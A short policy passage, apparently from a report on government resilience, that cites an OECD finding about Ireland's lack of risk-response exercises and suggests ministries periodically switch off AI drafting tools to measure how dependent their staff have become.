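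Governments may also need to test their responses regularly. The OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* found that Ireland identified emerging risks well but held no regular exercises to test its response to them. A ministry could start by switching off its AI drafting system for a day and seeing which teams finish their work. A single day wouldn't show whether essential services could run for a year without AI, but repeating the exercise would show how quickly the ministry was losing the ability to work without it.
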